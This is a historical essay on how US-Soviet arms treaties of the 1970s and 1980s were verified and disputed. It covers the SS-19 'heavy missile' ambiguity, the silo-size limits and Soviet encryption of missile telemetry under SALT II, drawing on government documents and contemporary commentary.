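# Treaty ambiguity and technical anomalies read as deliberate cheating

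## How arms treaties were monitored and who decided that one was broken

An arms control treaty limits the number, type, testing or use of weapons, and each member state has to find out whether the others are complying. States have often accused one another of cheating. Some accusations held up, but others began with a clause that two governments read differently, a measurement too imprecise to show whether a violation had occurred, or an odd signal that had an innocent cause. Many of the best documented disputes concern agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union made in the 1970s. In 1972, their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which capped the launchers for long-range missiles. A second round of talks led to the SALT II treaty in 1979.

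No court had authority over these agreements, so each government judged the other, using evidence that it had gathered itself and mostly kept secret. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University, in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), concluded from the lack of a court that a government did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt before it acted, only evidence strong enough to cause unease.

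### What the sensors could show

Evidence of compliance came from "national technical means", the diplomatic name for a state's own satellites, radars, listening posts and seismometers. Until 1970 the United States had officially asked for inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union had usually refused, calling inspection an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) describes the compromise in the 1972 agreements. Each side would monitor the other with its own technical means, and neither would interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. An exception let existing construction and overhaul practices continue. Neither agreement defined national technical means. Soviet negotiators distinguished them from espionage without explaining the difference, and the American delegation did not press for an explanation.

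Milburn and Watman listed what the American equipment could do, but they were outsiders, and Perry warned that published estimates varied wildly. They put the resolution of the newest photographic satellites at six inches to a foot from 100 miles up, enough to count silos and watch submarine yards, though the cameras could not see through clouds or roofs. Radars in Turkey and the Pacific tracked missile tests (the United States had just lost its stations in Iran), and infrared satellites detected the exhaust plumes. Other satellites picked up telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a flight test.

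Telemetry mattered because some treaty limits covered features that cameras could not photograph. One was throw-weight, the weight a missile can send toward its target: its warheads, the stage that releases them, and any decoys or other devices for getting past defences. Analysts estimated throw-weight partly from the rate at which the missile burned its fuel, which the telemetry recorded. The accuracy of their estimate depended on how much of the signal they could read.

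Milburn and Watman also used a simple calculation to defend the system. A secret new weapon has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. This assumes that the four chances are independent, which favours the system, since a state that hides one stage well will probably hide the next one well too. The calculation also covers only the chance of noticing something. Perry, who wrote that "ambiguity is the key," worried more about what happens next, when a government sees small and gradual signs but cannot tell what they mean.

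### From a signal to a finding

Analysts first used photographs and recordings to estimate things like a missile's weight or the size of an explosion. Lawyers and officials compared the estimate with the treaty and with anything the two sides had written down about its meaning. A committee from several agencies then proposed a finding on whether the treaty had been broken. The President decided whether to adopt the finding, and whether to raise the matter with Moscow privately or announce it.

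Under President Carter, working groups of the National Security Council did the committee's job and sent him their recommendations, according to a State Department account summarised in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical paper from a conservative think tank. President Reagan set up a dedicated committee in November 1982. His directive, the White House's *Establishment of National Security Council Arms Control Verification Committee* (1982), made the national security adviser chair and gave seats to the State and Defense departments, the Director of Central Intelligence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It acknowledged that verification could involve policy judgments as well as intelligence ones. It also ordered a permanent "Red Team" to work out how the Soviets might evade an agreement,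 but did not order a team to look for innocent explanations.

The President himself may have decided less than this chain suggests. In February 1987 Kraemer, Linhard and Brooks of the National Security Council staff told the national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, in *NSDD on Soviet Noncompliance Report* that they had drafted that year's directive from his decisions on the findings. For the previous three reports, the adviser had talked the directive through with Reagan, usually at a morning briefing, with no covering memo on the issues and options. One reason they gave was "past experience on involving the President in the details of such issues". The staff still had to fit the findings into the report and finish its detailed analyses. Carlucci then gave Reagan a form, in *Report on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, with two choices, OK and NO. According to an editors'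 note, Reagan chose neither, although his name is at the end of the finished directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*. In that year at least, "the President has determined" seems to have meant that his adviser had settled an argument among agencies.

Private complaints about the SALT and ABM agreements went to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a US-Soviet body set up in 1972 to discuss compliance. It could work well, as when both sides acknowledged and repaired a Soviet breach without a public quarrel. By 1976 the Soviet Union had fallen behind in dismantling old missile launchers, which it had to scrap as new submarine missiles replaced them. According to the Heritage Foundation, Soviet representatives admitted in the SCC that 41 launchers were late, before the Americans had raised the matter. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed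 to start no more sea trials of missile submarines until then.

Sources disagree about whether the Reagan administration gave the SCC a fair chance. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily played down the commission between 1981 and 1985. The White House directive *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* of 20 December 1985, which has the same title as the 1987 directive, claimed "extensive exchanges" in the SCC and through other diplomatic channels. It also mentioned a June 1985 understanding on some cases of operating air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time, so the two sides could still agree on technical matters.

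The United States might have to reveal what it knew to stop a violation, and Perry pointed out that this could expose the technique it had used to find out. The public reports of 1985 gave conclusions but little of the evidence, and they left out any issue that Washington had not yet raised with Moscow.

### Four questions in every case

An accusation of cheating combines four separate questions: what happened, what the treaty required, whether the event violated it, and why the state did it.

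The Heritage Foundation's account also describes an early alarm in 1973, when American surveillance found the Soviet Union building some 150 extra silos at its missile fields. The Interim Agreement banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Nobody disputed the construction or the ban, but it was unclear whether these silos were launchers, and a theory about Soviet motives could not have settled that. They had the cylindrical shape, blow-away doors and suspension gear of missile silos. Soviet officials said that they were for launch control, which the agreement allowed. After talks in 1975 and 1976 and a review of the intelligence, the United States closed the matter in early 1977, on the basis that the silos were then serving as launch control facilities.

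A state that breaks a binding obligation through delay or carelessness has normally still committed a violation, but some rules make intention part of the test. SALT II banned "deliberate" concealment, so a state alleging a breach of that clause had to claim that the concealment was intentional. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the parties agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

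### Which words bound whom

Deciding whether a SALT agreement had been broken was hard because the agreements came with many side documents. The articles of a treaty bind the parties once it is in force. Agreed statements and common understandings are interpretations that both sides accepted and recorded beside the text. The two differ in how formally they were recorded, but either side can hold the other to both. A unilateral statement is one party's interpretation, which the other has not accepted.

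The negotiators had left mobile land-based ICBMs to later talks, but on 20 May 1972 the American delegation declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the objectives of the Interim Agreement. A Soviet deployment would have gone against this statement without breaking any agreed rule. In 1975 a senator pressed James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, to call certain Soviet missile changes a clear violation. Perry quotes his answer about the American statement: "I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets."

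A country's one-sided promise about its own conduct is different. In June 1979 the Soviet Union made a statement about its Backfire bomber, and the White House treated it as a political commitment not to give the aircraft the ability to strike American territory.

The agreements themselves also differed in standing, as the White House (1984) set out in its first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance and in later papers:

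| Agreement | Standing in the mid-1980s | What a breach would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | In force, with no end date | Breach of a legal obligation |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Five-year agreement, expired; observed politically | Legal while in force, political afterwards |
| SALT II (1979) | Signed, never ratified; observed politically | Legal before 1981, political afterwards |
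| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Signed, not yet ratified | Breach of the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963), Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Geneva Protocol (1925) | In force | Breach of a legal obligation |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | A political document from the start | Breach of a political commitment |

Claims that SALT II was broken need the most care, because the obligations under it changed. International law obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its "object and purpose" while ratification is pending. That duty lapsed in 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify. After that, the two countries had only a reciprocal political promise not to undercut the treaty, which the White House dated from 1981 in some papers and 1982 in others. A Soviet practice that broke international law in 1980 could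 therefore have broken only a political promise in 1983.

### The reports of 1984 and 1985

Congress asked for the January 1984 report, and later made such reports an annual duty. The first covered seven issues. A second administration report followed in February 1985, and the directive behind it, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985) of 6 February, shows which grades had moved:

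| Issue | January 1984 | February 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and toxin weapons | Violation | Violation |
| Notice of the Zapad-81 military exercise | Violation | Violation |
| Coding of missile telemetry | Violation | Violation |
| Radar near Krasnoyarsk | Almost certain violation | Violation |
| SS-25 missile as a second "new type" | Probable violation | Violation |
| Deployment of the SS-16 missile | Probable violation | Probable violation |
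| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Likely violation |

The February directive added twelve issues, some with findings weaker than a violation. It called one activity a "potential violation" and another an "ambiguous situation", and found the evidence on a third insufficient to judge. It found that two were not violations, including the conversion of a dismantled missile submarine to carry cruise missiles, which the White House considered lawful but still called a threat. The findings were not always consistent. On the simultaneous operation of air-defence and missile-defence equipment, the directive called the evidence insufficient for a full assessment but concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably" broken the rule.

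The public summary of 1984 gave words such as "probable" and "likely" no numerical meaning, and they covered different kinds of doubt. With the SS-16, Washington was unsure what was at the site. The Krasnoyarsk radar was plainly there, and the dispute was about its purpose. Even when the White House made a firm finding of "violation", its account of the facts could change. It reached that finding on the Zapad-81 exercise in 1984, 1985 and 1987. In 1984 it said Moscow's notice was inadequate, in 1985 it said Moscow had not given the required prior notice, and by 1987 it was again describing a notice that lacked some of the required information.

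Beyond the individual findings, the 1984 summary described an expanding pattern of "violations or possible violations", so doubtful cases counted towards the pattern. The report of 23 December 1985 asserted a "pattern of Soviet noncompliance" and listed seven agreements as violated, with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a likely eighth. The missile-defence findings in the February directive also used doubtful cases to support a larger claim. Four of them, none a firm violation, each included a warning that Moscow might be preparing a defence of its whole territory. A fifth finding combined those four with the radar and repeated the warning.

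Moscow insisted that it was in complete compliance. It had answered the 1984 report with its own charges against the United States, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). Some American officials also had doubts. One, quoted anonymously in The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985), called the December report a "political document" that gave an unbalanced picture. On the day that report went to Congress, the administration let it be known that it would keep honouring SALT II after the treaty's expiry date of 31 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

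That policy lasted five months. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the Interim Agreement or SALT II, and the White House later said the main reason was the continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance. The United States stayed within the SALT II limits until 28 November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

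## The SS-19 and the undefined heavy missile

Long before the reports of the 1980s, some Americans accused the Soviet Union of cheating on the Interim Agreement with the SS-19 missile. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1974 to replace the SS-11, a much smaller ICBM. Article II of the agreement banned both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The agreement did not define either word, and the critics considered the SS-19 heavy while the Soviet Union called it light.

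According to the introduction to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement*, the Americans wanted Article II to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile in 1972 and a particular worry in Washington. Nobody disputed that the SS-9 was heavy and the SS-11 light, but the SS-19 fell between them. Article IV, in the National Academies' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, subject to the other articles. Replacing an SS-11 with a bigger missile was therefore legal unless the new one counted as heavy.

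### Why the agreement had no definition

According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), the American delegation asked for a definition of a heavy missile and proposed a dividing line at a fixed volume in cubic metres. The Soviet negotiators refused, saying that both sides "knew what was meant" and could tell the classes apart. In July 1972 testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973), William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, told senators that the Soviet delegation had avoided specifics, especially numbers, for most of the talks.

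A week before the signing, the Americans were still looking for a definition of a heavy missile. On 19 May 1972 Kissinger (1972), President Nixon's national security adviser, suggested one to Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation. Neither side would replace a light missile with one "significantly larger" than the largest light missile on either side, and a side understanding would define "significantly" as 10%. Three days later, in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith judged that the Soviets were unlikely to agree to any definition. He thought the likely outcome was a joint statement about silos, plus any unilateral statement the United States wanted to make about missiles.

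The Moscow summit nearly produced a stronger limit. On 23 May, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon told Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that a critic could claim in the Senate that modernisation allowed a missile to double in size. Nixon suggested addressing this with a unilateral American statement. Brezhnev objected that it would look like "one kind of an agreement in Moscow and another in Washington". He preferred a mutual rule against any significant increase in "either silo or missile", with a percentage to be worked out after he had consulted his colleagues.

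Brezhnev noticed the gap in Article IV. He said that if the text allowed "replacement" as well as modernisation, a side could swap one type of missile for another with a greater volume. Nixon replied that replacing a missile could not by itself increase the volume. Kissinger said the two sides had agreed on the word long ago, and Brezhnev dropped the point.

Two days later, the draft covered only silos, and Kissinger accepted it when he met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* records their argument about the wording. The Soviet draft ruled out any increase in silo size, and the Americans had just cleared this with their government. Gromyko then offered to permit increases that were not "substantial", and called this a concession to the Americans. Kissinger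 wanted a limit of 10–15% in writing. Smirnov thought it inappropriate to be "over-specific" in such a big document, and asked what they would do about an increase of 15½%. By this point Kissinger was describing Brezhnev's assurances as being about "silo dimensions".

The two sides signed on 26 May. They agreed that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased", and recorded a common understanding that this meant no more than 10–15%. In a unilateral statement, the American delegation regretted that the Soviet side would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. It said the United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then operational on either side. The delegation had drafted these words by 23 May, the day Brezhnev objected to unilateral statements. In a later *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the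 Delegation*, Smith (1972) confirmed to Kissinger in Moscow that the delegation would use them.

The conversation of 23 May is weak evidence of a Soviet promise. Brezhnev's agreement depended on a percentage that he had not yet accepted, and three days later he signed a text that did not limit the size of missiles. But the conversation does show that he understood what the Americans wanted, which makes it hard to explain the SS-19 as a misunderstanding.

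### What the administration told Congress

In remarks at the White House on 15 June 1972, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, Kissinger said that the agreement prohibited converting light ICBMs into heavy missiles and that "verifiable provisions and criteria" supported the ban, specifically the limit on enlarging silos. This was accurate but omitted that the parties had failed to define a heavy missile. He also said that a safeguard barred replacing a light missile with one larger than the heaviest existing light missile. The agreed documents contained no such safeguard, and the closest thing to it was the American unilateral statement.

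He seems to have known this was a weak point. At a press briefing the same day, he warned against "legalistic interpretations" and against challenges to numbers that the agreement did not specify but that the United States had made clear in its own interpretation. He said any significant challenge of that kind would threaten the whole basis of the new relationship with Moscow.

### How large the SS-19 was, and when Washington knew

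According to the Heritage Foundation, the SS-19 was more than 60% larger in volume than the SS-11, the largest light missile in 1972. Both sides had agreed that "significantly" meant 10–15% for silos. If the same margin applied to missiles, the SS-19 far exceeded the threshold for a heavy missile under the American statement.

Senator Gordon Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, wrote that the Soviet Union had reportedly first flight-tested the SS-19 in early 1973, but that American intelligence was not confident enough of its size and throw-weight to question Moscow until early 1975, after deployment had begun. Humphrey opposed SALT II and wanted to show that verification was slow, so his dates need some caution. He also reported that American estimates of the volume of Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about 10%, which was too little to explain a difference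 of 60%. Once the estimates were complete, the two governments disagreed mostly about the meaning of "heavy".

If Humphrey's date for the first test is right, the SS-19 flew less than a year after the signing, and its design must have been well advanced in May 1972. The Soviet negotiators therefore had a good reason to refuse a definition that would have banned it. This does not prove deception, because they refused openly and the American statement recorded their refusal.

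### Violation, circumvention or neither

The Heritage Foundation called the deployment a violation of the "spirit" of Article II and a "direct refutation" of the American statement. It listed the deployment with three other kinds of Soviet breach of the SALT I agreements, including deliberate concealment and testing an air-defence radar in a missile-defence role. It did not accuse the Soviet Union of building the silos too large.

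Humphrey called the SS-19 an "obvious circumvention" of Article II, meaning that it defeated the article's purpose. He complained that when Washington finally raised the matter, the Soviets insisted that the missile was light and Washington accepted this at once. He also claimed that the Soviets had always considered it heavy. If that was true, their answer was dishonest, but the agreement still did not define a heavy missile. Humphrey exaggerated when he wrote that the United States had threatened in 1972 to abrogate the agreement over such a missile. The statement on heavy missiles contains no such threat, and Kissinger's warning to the press was much vaguer.

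Some opponents of SALT denied that there had been any violation. They pointed out that the agreement allowed replacement, that the Soviet delegation had refused to define a heavy missile, and that the Americans had recorded this refusal themselves. They blamed Kissinger for promising Congress a safeguard that he had not obtained. They still thought the new Soviet missiles were dangerous, and wanted the United States to withdraw under the clause that let a party leave when its "supreme interests" were in jeopardy.

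Officially, the United States also held that there had been no violation. Matthew Nimetz, the counselor of the State Department, said in November 1978 that the United States had never found the Soviet Union out of compliance with SALT I. Schlesinger doubted that the American statement on heavy missiles bound Moscow. Even the Reagan administration, which was much readier to allege violations, left the SS-19 out of its 1984 report.

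The opponents who saw no violation had the better reading of the text. The shared meaning of "heavy" covered missiles like the SS-9, and the two sides had never agreed to extend it to missiles of intermediate size. The strongest point against Moscow is that its negotiators had said no definition was necessary because everyone knew the difference, and it then deployed a missile that the two sides classified differently. But the Americans had not relied on that assurance. Their own statement shows that they knew the definition was missing when they signed. Both governments had seen the loophole that allowed the SS-19, and the American drafters had tried to close it, so it is only partly fair to blame their drafting. The more serious American mistakes were to settle for a limit on silos and then to let Congress believe that missiles were limited too.

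### Why the silo limit did not limit the missile

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter: V = πd²h/4, where d is the diameter and h the depth. The common understanding limited the increase in "dimensions" to 10–15%. It did not say whether both could grow at once, or which end of the range was the limit. These choices made a large difference to the volume:

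| What grows | Extra volume at 10% | Extra volume at 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth only | 10% | 15% |
| Diameter only | 21% (1.10² = 1.21) | 32% (1.15² = 1.3225) |
| Both | 33% (1.10³ = 1.331) | 52% (1.15³ = 1.521) |

Even the most generous reading allows an increase of 52%, less than the 60% by which the missile had grown. The silos could still have complied with the rule, because a missile does not fill its silo. If a silo grew by 32% and the missile inside it by 60%, the new missile would take up about 1.21 times as large a share of the space as the old one (1.60 ÷ 1.32). By volume alone, it would fit if the old missile had filled less than about 83% of the original silo. A limit on silos could therefore slow the growth of missiles, but a designer could get around it by using more of the space.

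The parties still disagreed about the silo rule in November 1975, according to the draft of SALT II in the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. The Soviet text kept the limit of "10–15" percent on increases in "dimensions". The American text limited increases in internal length and internal diameter to 15 percent. Another sentence, which the parties had not agreed on, would have limited the sum of the two percentage increases to 15 if both dimensions grew. Under that sentence, a silo's volume could have grown by at most 32 percent, if the whole increase went into the diameter.

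SALT II used the same figure but applied it directly to volume. Article IV, as published in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, barred either side from increasing a silo's original internal volume by more than 32%. Each side could increase depth, diameter or both. A silo could become 32% deeper at its original width, or about 15% wider at its original depth. A silo made 10% wider could also become about 9% deeper.

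The drafters also closed two loopholes in the new limit. A state could otherwise have made a silo much wider but shallower, keeping the increase in volume within 32%. A common understanding prevented this by capping the increase in each dimension at the amount that would by itself raise the volume by 32%. An agreed statement defined the "original" size as the size on 26 May 1972, or on the day the silo became operational if that was later, so a state could not enlarge a silo in stages and measure each increase from the last one.

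### How SALT II defined "heavy"

The United States had still not obtained a definition of a heavy missile when the November 1975 draft was written. Its proposal in the Ford Library document covered any ICBM with a greater volume or throw-weight than the largest "non-heavy" missile deployed before the signing. The final treaty replaced volume with launch-weight, the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. It defined an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by 18 June 1979. One of the treaty's common understandings identified that missile as the SS-19.

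In SALT II, the United States gave up its claim that the SS-19 was heavy. It had stated in 1972 that a light missile could not be significantly larger than the SS-11, but SALT II allowed light missiles as heavy as the SS-19, so the SS-19s already in Soviet silos were legal. The new limit applied to both countries, and the treaty allowed each of them one new type of light ICBM, so the United States could build one as heavy as the SS-19.

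The Soviet Union also made a concession by accepting the kind of written definition it had refused in 1972. SALT II repeated the ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones, but added an agreed upper limit for a light missile, which also applied to submarine missiles. A separate paragraph banned any ICBM heavier than the SS-18, the heaviest heavy missile.

Weight was a better measure than volume of what a missile could deliver, but it was harder to check from a photograph. The Carter administration said that SALT II drew a clear line between light and heavy missiles. Humphrey called this "absolutely false" because the two sides had no agreed figures for the SS-19's launch-weight or throw-weight. He was right that the figures were missing from the treaty, but the definition did settle the status of the SS-19 and of any missile that was plainly heavier. The two sides could still disagree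 about a new missile of nearly the same weight. American analysts would then have to compare their estimates of the two missiles' weights, relying partly on telemetry that, by Humphrey's account, the Soviet Union had been encoding on a large scale since 1974.

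## Coded missile-test signals under SALT II

The weight limits in SALT II made Soviet telemetry more important to the United States, but the Soviet Union was already sending some of it in code. The treaty let each side encrypt its test signals unless this impeded verification, but it did not list the signals that verification required. In 1984 the Reagan administration found that Soviet encryption had broken this rule, which the Soviet Union denied.

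### What a missile's signals reveal

A missile's telemetry includes readings such as acceleration and fuel flow. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the signals usually use 40 to 60 channels. Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, put the number at about 50 and quoted an American official who said that losing the fuel-flow data alone would make it hard for analysts to work out the missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight.

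An engine's thrust is roughly the mass of fuel it burns each second multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration that the missile's own instruments record gives the missile's mass at that moment (m = F/a). At lift-off, this mass is the launch-weight. When the last stage burns out, it is the empty stage plus the throw-weight.

If a missile's last stage burns 20 kg of fuel a second and the exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres per second, the thrust is 60,000 newtons. If the missile is accelerating at 40 m/s² just before burnout, its mass is 1,500 kg, and if the empty stage weighs 500 kg, the throw-weight is 1,000 kg. An analyst who had to guess the fuel flow and was 5% too high would calculate a total mass of 1,575 kg and a throw-weight of 1,075 kg, which is 7.5% too high. SALT II treated a missile as a new type if its throw-weight differed from the old one's by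 more than 5%, so a small error in one channel could make a permitted missile appear to violate the treaty.

Analysts also had to know which parts to include in a missile's throw-weight. The *SALT II Text* (1979) included a device for aiming a single warhead only if it could add no more than 1,000 metres per second to the warhead's speed, so analysts needed to know how powerful the device was.

A missile with several warheads carries them on a small platform that turns, aims and releases them separately. Telemetry and radar can both reveal these manoeuvres. Bennett and Kupperman (1979), in *The Battle Over Verification*, disagreed about how well the United States could verify the treaty after losing its monitoring stations in Iran. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that a release manoeuvre counted as a warhead under SALT rules even if the platform released nothing.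 He admitted that losing the stations made some measurements less certain, but thought other equipment could compensate. A radar in the Aleutian Islands tracked falling warheads, which allowed analysts to calculate throw-weight, and satellite photographs showed the missiles' dimensions. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, replied that the United States had lost virtually all its ability to verify throw-weight and engine performance. If Bennett was right, encryption did less harm, because analysts could get some of the same measurements without decoding the signals.

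### What Article XV allowed

Article XV of SALT II kept the 1972 bans on interfering with the other side's technical means and on deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The Second Common Understanding to the article applied the concealment rule to telemetry. Each side could transmit its test data as it liked, including in code, but could not deliberately deny the data to the other side "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

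The Second Common Understanding mentioned encryption only as an example of denial, so the rule arguably also covered a missile that recorded its data instead of transmitting them. Robinson had reported that the Soviet Union was developing a capsule to parachute tapes of the data to the ground, and that the draft treaty did not specifically rule out this method.

The text was less clear about motive. Under the Second Common Understanding, the ban depended on whether the denial of data impeded verification. But an agreed statement defined deliberate concealment as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which sounds more like a test of purpose. If only the effect mattered, a state that coded its data to protect a missile design would still be in breach once the other side could no longer check the limits, but it would have a defence if purpose mattered too. The effect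 test fits the telemetry rule better, since that rule attached the word "deliberate" to the denial of data, and encrypting a signal is always deliberate.

Even under the effect test, somebody had to decide how much encryption was too much. According to the Washington Post, American negotiators in 1979 and Reagan officials in 1986 conceded that this was a "judgment call". Only the monitoring side knew whether encryption had impeded its work, because only it knew what it could intercept and what it could learn in other ways.

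The United States could not explain its judgment without revealing some of what it could intercept. If it had asked Moscow to stop coding the fuel-flow channel, Soviet engineers would have learned that the Americans could receive that channel and relied on it. They could also have wondered whether the Americans were unable to receive the other channels. But if Washington named no channels, Moscow could say that it did not know which ones mattered. Steven Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, called the treaty "maddeningly vague" on encryption. He attributed this partly to the American wish to protect intelligence capabilities and partly to both countries' wish to keep the right to encrypt. By the time he wrote, Moscow was pressing the United States for more specific charges.

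### How the two sides agreed on a vague rule

For several years, American negotiators were not allowed to mention telemetry. According to the Washington Post, they had to argue about "deliberate concealment measures" without naming the one that worried them most, until a Soviet negotiator used the word "telemetry."

In or shortly before July 1977, President Carter's Special Coordination Committee, a group of senior officials that prepared his SALT positions, decided to push for a ban on every form of telemetry denial, including encryption and "encapsulation". Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, reserved judgment on whether to raise the ban with the Soviets yet. He later became a leading advocate of a firm stand. By January 1979, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979), some officials were accusing him of exaggerating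 the data's importance and setting back the treaty.

Sources disagree about whether the United States asked the Soviet Union for a total ban on encryption. The New York Times reported that American negotiators had sought a ban in the autumn of 1978 and failed. The Washington Post later wrote that they had not proposed one, mainly because they thought Moscow would never accept it. Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, remembered the American position as "No encryption, period."

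The dispute had become serious after July 1978, when the Soviet Union tested an SS-18 and sent much of its telemetry in code. That December, in the *Letter From President Carter to Secretary of State Vance*, Carter instructed Cyrus Vance to warn Gromyko, if necessary, that the talks could break down over the issue. He wrote that adequate verification was essential for ratification and underlined "essential".

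Gromyko accepted the general principle. Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, reported on 22 December that Gromyko regarded the Soviet wording as an obligation and thought the SCC could consider disputes about it. But the Soviets had been claiming that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, and Gromyko had not directly withdrawn this claim. If telemetry was irrelevant, encrypting it could not impede verification, so a ban limited to encryption that impeded verification would not have banned any.

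Vance tried to solve this with an example. In the *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), he reported telling Gromyko the next day that the practice of 29 July, evidently the coding used in the SS-18 test, would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him and said he would recommend the modified text to the Politburo.

Using an entire test as the example cleverly avoided naming channels, but it did not show how much encryption would be acceptable on the next missile. Gromyko's silence was also weak evidence of agreement. The meeting was mostly one-on-one without interpreters, and the State Department's historians found no other record of it. The United States had put its own interpretation on an unclear rule, as it had with heavy missiles in 1972.

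On 21 December, while the two ministers were meeting, the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 with coded signals. American officials told the New York Times in January that Washington had warned Moscow that the new treaty would ban this kind of encoding. Moscow had not yet replied.

Edward Rowny called the December compromise a "Catch 22" in his *Engineer Memoirs*. He said the Soviets promised not to encrypt data covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to put what the Americans wanted into those provisions. He was right that the treaty did not list the data each side had to leave unencrypted. But he went too far in calling the arrangement meaningless, because SALT II limited launch-weight and throw-weight, and telemetry helped measure both.

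Gromyko's suggestion of using the SCC was also more useful than Rowny's account implies. According to Robinson, the United States complained there about encryption under the first SALT agreements, and the Soviet Union then stopped until the 1978 tests. A complete stop is doubtful, because Humphrey described large-scale encoding since 1974 and the Washington Post also dated the practice to the mid-1970s. But Miller wrote that after the United States refused to ratify SALT II, Moscow would not discuss compliance with that treaty in the SCC. This left the two sides without a forum for clarifying the vague rule.

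### The rise in encryption

Soviet encryption reportedly rose sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last chairman of the American SALT II delegation, told the Washington Post that in his "subjective view" the Soviets encrypted more because Washington had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty and would merely refrain from undercutting it. The legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose also lapsed in 1981. Much of the increase therefore came when Moscow was bound only by a political promise.

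Officials told the Washington Post that encryption was most extensive on the SS-25, which Moscow called a modernised SS-13 and Washington called an illegal second new type. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) reported that more than 90% of the missile's test data was encrypted. A list of alleged Soviet violations in the Congressional Record gave 95–100% for several missiles, including a version of the SS-18. These figures came from critics of Soviet compliance and warrant more caution than the general finding that encryption had increased.

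If the 90% figure was right and referred to channels, a missile with 50 channels had at most five that the Americans could read. Moscow could in theory have left exactly the right five uncoded, but if it did not know which channels mattered, as it could claim, it could not be confident that it had. The judgment call is much easier when nearly everything is in code, even if Washington still refuses to name the channels it needs.

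The Reagan administration called the encryption "deliberate impeding of verification", according to the Washington Post. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* of February 1985, Reagan complained that the Soviet Union had neither satisfactorily explained the conduct described in the 1984 report nor done enough to correct it. The Soviet Union maintained, publicly and through diplomatic channels, that its encryption stayed within what SALT II permitted.

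Despite the encryption, the administration was confident enough about the SS-25's throw-weight to declare the missile illegal, which made its complaint about encryption awkward. It could fairly answer that "impede" means hinder, not prevent, and that analysts who had to rely more on radar were working with worse data. But outsiders could not tell how much worse, because that depended on secret American capabilities.

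### Why Moscow encrypted more

The Soviet Union might have been hiding a breach, protecting ordinary military secrets, or using encryption to put pressure on Washington. These motives would have led to somewhat different behaviour:

| Explanation | What Moscow would encrypt | When encryption would rise | What might reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding a breach | Data that would expose an illegal missile | When that missile began its tests | Little, until the tests ended |
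| Military secrecy | Useful data on all advanced missiles, including their accuracy | When new missiles or better coding equipment became available | An agreement worth the loss of secrecy |
| Bargaining | Data that Washington particularly wanted | After a political setback | An American concession |

The Heritage Foundation believed that the Soviets encrypted the SS-25's telemetry to stop the United States from verifying that it was a new missile. The SS-25's legality was in doubt, so a wish to hide a breach could explain why its telemetry was the most heavily encrypted. It does not explain why the practice began, because the Soviets were already encoding telemetry in the mid-1970s, before SALT II limited throw-weight. If the list in the Congressional Record was accurate, they also encrypted nearly all the telemetry from several other missiles.

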